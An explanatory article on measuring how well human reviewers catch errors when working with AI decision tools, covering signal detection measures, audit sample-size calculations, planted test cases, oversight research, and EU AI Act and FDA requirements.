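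Area under the curve (AUC), a common measure in medical research, is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case looks more suspicious to the reviewer than a randomly chosen good one. It summarises performance across all possible thresholds, so it doesn't depend on which one the reviewer uses. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 has an AUC of 0.92 whether c is +0.5 or −0.5, even though the two error counts swap. In a second dental trial, by Mertens and colleagues, AI raised dentists' AUC from 0.85 to 0.89 but also led them to choose invasive treatment more often. The AUC can't show whether the extra treatment was justified.

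### Re-reviewing a random sample

The most direct check is to re-examine random samples of both approved and rejected cases, because calculating sensitivity and specificity requires both. Suppose an organisation approves 9,000 cases and rejects 1,000, and its auditors find that 0.5% of the sampled approvals and 40% of the sampled rejections were bad cases. That implies 45 bad cases approved and 400 rejected, so sensitivity is about 90%. It also implies 8,955 good cases approved and 600 rejected, so specificity is about 94%. The organisation can then use sensitivity and specificity to calculate d′ and c. If it had audited only approvals, it couldn't tell a change in its reviewers' threshold from a change in the base rate.

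Auditors should review cases without seeing the original decision or the tool's output. Otherwise, a false all-clear that misled the first reviewer may also mislead them.

The main cost is the size of the sample. Suppose an organisation wants to know whether missed cases have risen from 0.5% to 0.7% of approvals. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of approvals to audit in each period is

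n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With 0.005 and 0.007, the answer is about 23,400. Auditors would expect to find 117 missed cases in the first period and 164 in the second. At five minutes per case, each audit would take 1,950 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person.

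That assumes auditors never make mistakes. Suppose they recognise 80% of missed cases but also wrongly flag 1% of good approvals. The apparent rate of missed cases then rises from 1.40% to 1.55%, and most of the cases counted as missed are false alarms. The organisation would need about 91,000 audited approvals per period. If a definitive test could remove the false alarms, it would need about 29,300.

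Checking suspicious approvals more heavily takes fewer audits. If the tenth of approvals with the highest risk scores contains 60% of the missed cases, the miss rate within that tenth rises from 3% to 4.2%. Detecting that rise would take about 3,800 error-free audits per period. But it would overlook cases that the tool confidently scored as safe and the reviewer then passed, which are the misses that automation bias is most likely to cause.

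Re-review also can't settle every case. A second loan officer can give another opinion on a refused applicant but can't find out whether that person would have repaid, because lenders only observe repayment on loans they approve (the selective labels problem). A second radiologist may miss the same faint cancer as the first, so screening programmes still need to count interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next one is due.

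### Planting cases with known answers

An organisation can avoid searching for rare misses by adding cases with known answers to the normal workload. If 2.5% of real cases are bad and reviewers pass nearly all the good ones, about 0.5% of approvals are misses when reviewers catch 80% of bad cases, and about 0.7% are when they catch 72%. By the same formula, an organisation could detect that drop in the catch rate with about 440 planted bad cases in each period, instead of 23,400 audited approvals. It would also have to plant good cases to measure wrongful rejections.

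Someone has to build convincing test cases and make sure that a planted mammogram doesn't lead to a letter recalling a real woman. If the planted cases are all old or obvious, reviewers may do well on them and still miss new kinds of fraud or unusual tumours. The AI must process the planted cases as it would real ones, or the test will measure only how reviewers perform without it.

Planting too many bad cases can also change the behaviour the organisation is trying to measure, as the fake targets did in the simulated screening task. Evans and colleagues kept cancer rare by spreading 50 planted cancer cases over nine months. At that pace, a hospital of the same size would need more than six years to plant 440.

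### Leaving the tool out of some cases

Comparing one year with the next can mislead, because the mix of cases may change. An organisation can instead handle a random sample of cases without AI. If reviewers stop 6% of cases with the tool and 4% of similar cases without it in the same month, the tool has probably made them stricter. The organisation must still learn the outcomes or audit the decisions to find out whether reviewers stop the right cases. Detecting a difference between wrongful approval rates of 0.5% and 0.7% would take 23,400 audited approvals from each group.

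Withholding a useful tool may also be hard to justify if doing so could harm patients. People who are used to a tool may not work as they did before it arrived. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 examined how people's behaviour changes with repeated use.

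Suppose radiologists who have never used a tool catch 75% of cancers, while those used to it catch 80% with it and 70% when it is switched off. A hospital that switched the tool off for random cases would measure a ten-point gain, although introducing it had raised sensitivity by only five points. This comparison could also miss an increase in recalls if constant alarms made radiologists more suspicious of every scan, because recalls might then rise equally with and without the tool.

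Wang and Baiocchi recommend assigning reviewers, rather than cases, to work with or without the tool. Some reviewers would always have the tool, some would never have it, and others would start or stop using it at different times. Comparing these groups separates the effect of first using the tool from the effects of getting used to it and losing it. But the design requires enough reviewers for every group, including some who must always work without the tool. It also assumes that the tool stays the same, although suppliers often make updates.

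### Keeping a log of changes

The easiest precaution is to record every change to the tool's threshold, with the date, the old and new settings, the reason, and the expected effect on wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections. If wrongful rejections rise in March, the organisation can check whether somebody changed the threshold in February.

The log should also cover software updates, new equipment, and rules about which cases get a second reviewer. A log of threshold settings alone would not have included the upgrade that tripled the British programme's recall rate. But a log can't record a change in a reviewer's own threshold or show whether decisions got better or worse. It mainly helps an organisation decide when to run an audit and explain the results.

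Someone also has to be responsible for checking the totals. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one AI-generated report, from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns across many cases, and also describes a compliance layer that enforces legal and contractual duties. In its hospital example, a senior radiologist audits decisions and safety officers watch for changes in the AI's performance. A radiologist reading one scan can catch a mistake in it but can't tell from it that the department has begun recalling more healthy women.

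### Judging oversight by signal detection

An organisation may also want to test the people who supervise an AI. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue that overseers are effective only if they can reliably detect the AI's errors, and propose using signal detection theory to study how well they do so. The signal is an error by the AI, so d′ measures how well an overseer can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and c measures how much evidence the overseer needs before reporting an error.

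An overseer with a low d′ may need better training or more information, while one with a high c may need more authority or less fear of blame. Langer and colleagues point out that features of the task, the system and the person can affect either measure.

They extend the approach to unfair outputs, which is harder because someone must first choose a standard of fairness. An overseer who applies a different standard will seem to make mistakes even if they notice everything. Researchers have only begun to test this kind of judgement empirically. *Detecting Gender Discrimination* (2026), which applies signal detection theory to people's judgements of discrimination, describes itself as a first step beyond conceptual uses of the theory.

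Langer and colleagues' measures don't directly show the balance between wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections, because they combine the AI's false alarms and misses. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 80 good cases and wrongly clears 20 bad ones. One overseer corrects 60 of the wrong flags and none of the wrong clearances, while another corrects 48 wrong flags and 12 wrong clearances. Both correct 60 of the 100 errors, so if neither changes any correct decisions, their d′ and c are identical. Yet the first leaves 20 wrongful approvals and 20 wrongful rejections, and the second leaves 8 and 32. To see the balance, an organisation would have to score each overseer's decisions on flagged cases separately from those on cleared cases.

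Studies can also use the same symbols for different things. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a "hit" is accepting correct AI advice after an initial disagreement, so c measures how readily people take advice. In Benk and Miller's study, c measured how readily people reported a theme in a word puzzle. A fall in c makes wrongful rejections more likely only if the study treats a bad case as the signal.

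### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including those for credit scoring and many medical uses. Article 15 requires these systems to be appropriately accurate, and suppliers must state the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions. The article doesn't prescribe sensitivity and specificity as metrics, and it covers only the accuracy of the system itself, so a supplier could declare an AUC and leave buyers to find out how many errors their staff make with the tool.

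Article 14, on human oversight, requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can supervise them effectively. This includes understanding a system's limits, staying aware of automation bias, and being able to override or stop the system. The article doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors people catch. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, warns that merely adding a human doesn't ensure better outcomes.

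One rule in Article 14 does affect the error balance directly. When a remote biometric system, such as facial recognition, identifies someone, at least two people must generally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Because they must all agree, the rule should reduce false matches but also lead people to reject more true ones.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to check compliance with Article 14. An auditor could use a checklist, confirming for example that overseers have been trained and that the system has a stop button. This takes few resources, but a company could tick every box while its overseers miss most errors. Or researchers could watch overseers at work and count how many of the AI's errors they catch. This would give evidence of whether oversight works, but it needs expert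 staff, the results may not apply elsewhere, and it is unclear how often to repeat the test after software updates or staff changes. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, with an empirical test when the checklist gives no clear answer. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

Neither article applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Commission can limit some of the requirements,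 including Articles 14 and 15, where product safety law already gives equivalent protection.

The detailed standards are late too. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, standards bodies had by then published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. The rest were still in development and could still specify how to measure accuracy or test oversight.

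Suppliers will also have to monitor their systems after sale. The Commission was going to set a binding template for their monitoring plans, but the 2026 regulation replaced it with a voluntary one, due by 2 September 2027. That template could include collecting data on both kinds of error from users, but suppliers would be free to ignore it. Organisations that use high-risk systems will have to keep the systems' logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for breast screening, where a missed cancer may take a year or more to come to light.

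### US guidance on medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closer to asking for measurements of both kinds of error when a person uses the tool. Its guidance on software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), recommends testing how well readers perform with the software. It describes sensitivity and specificity as useful measures alongside those based on the whole ROC curve, such as AUC. A manufacturer that followed this advice could show whether its product had moved readers' thresholds.

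But FDA guidance isn't binding, and these studies take place before the product goes on sale, often using cases in which disease is far more common than in a clinic. In a January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the agency also recommended that manufacturers plan how to monitor performance after release. Both documents address manufacturers, so neither requires a hospital to find out how many patients its doctors wrongly clear or wrongly recall when they use the tool.
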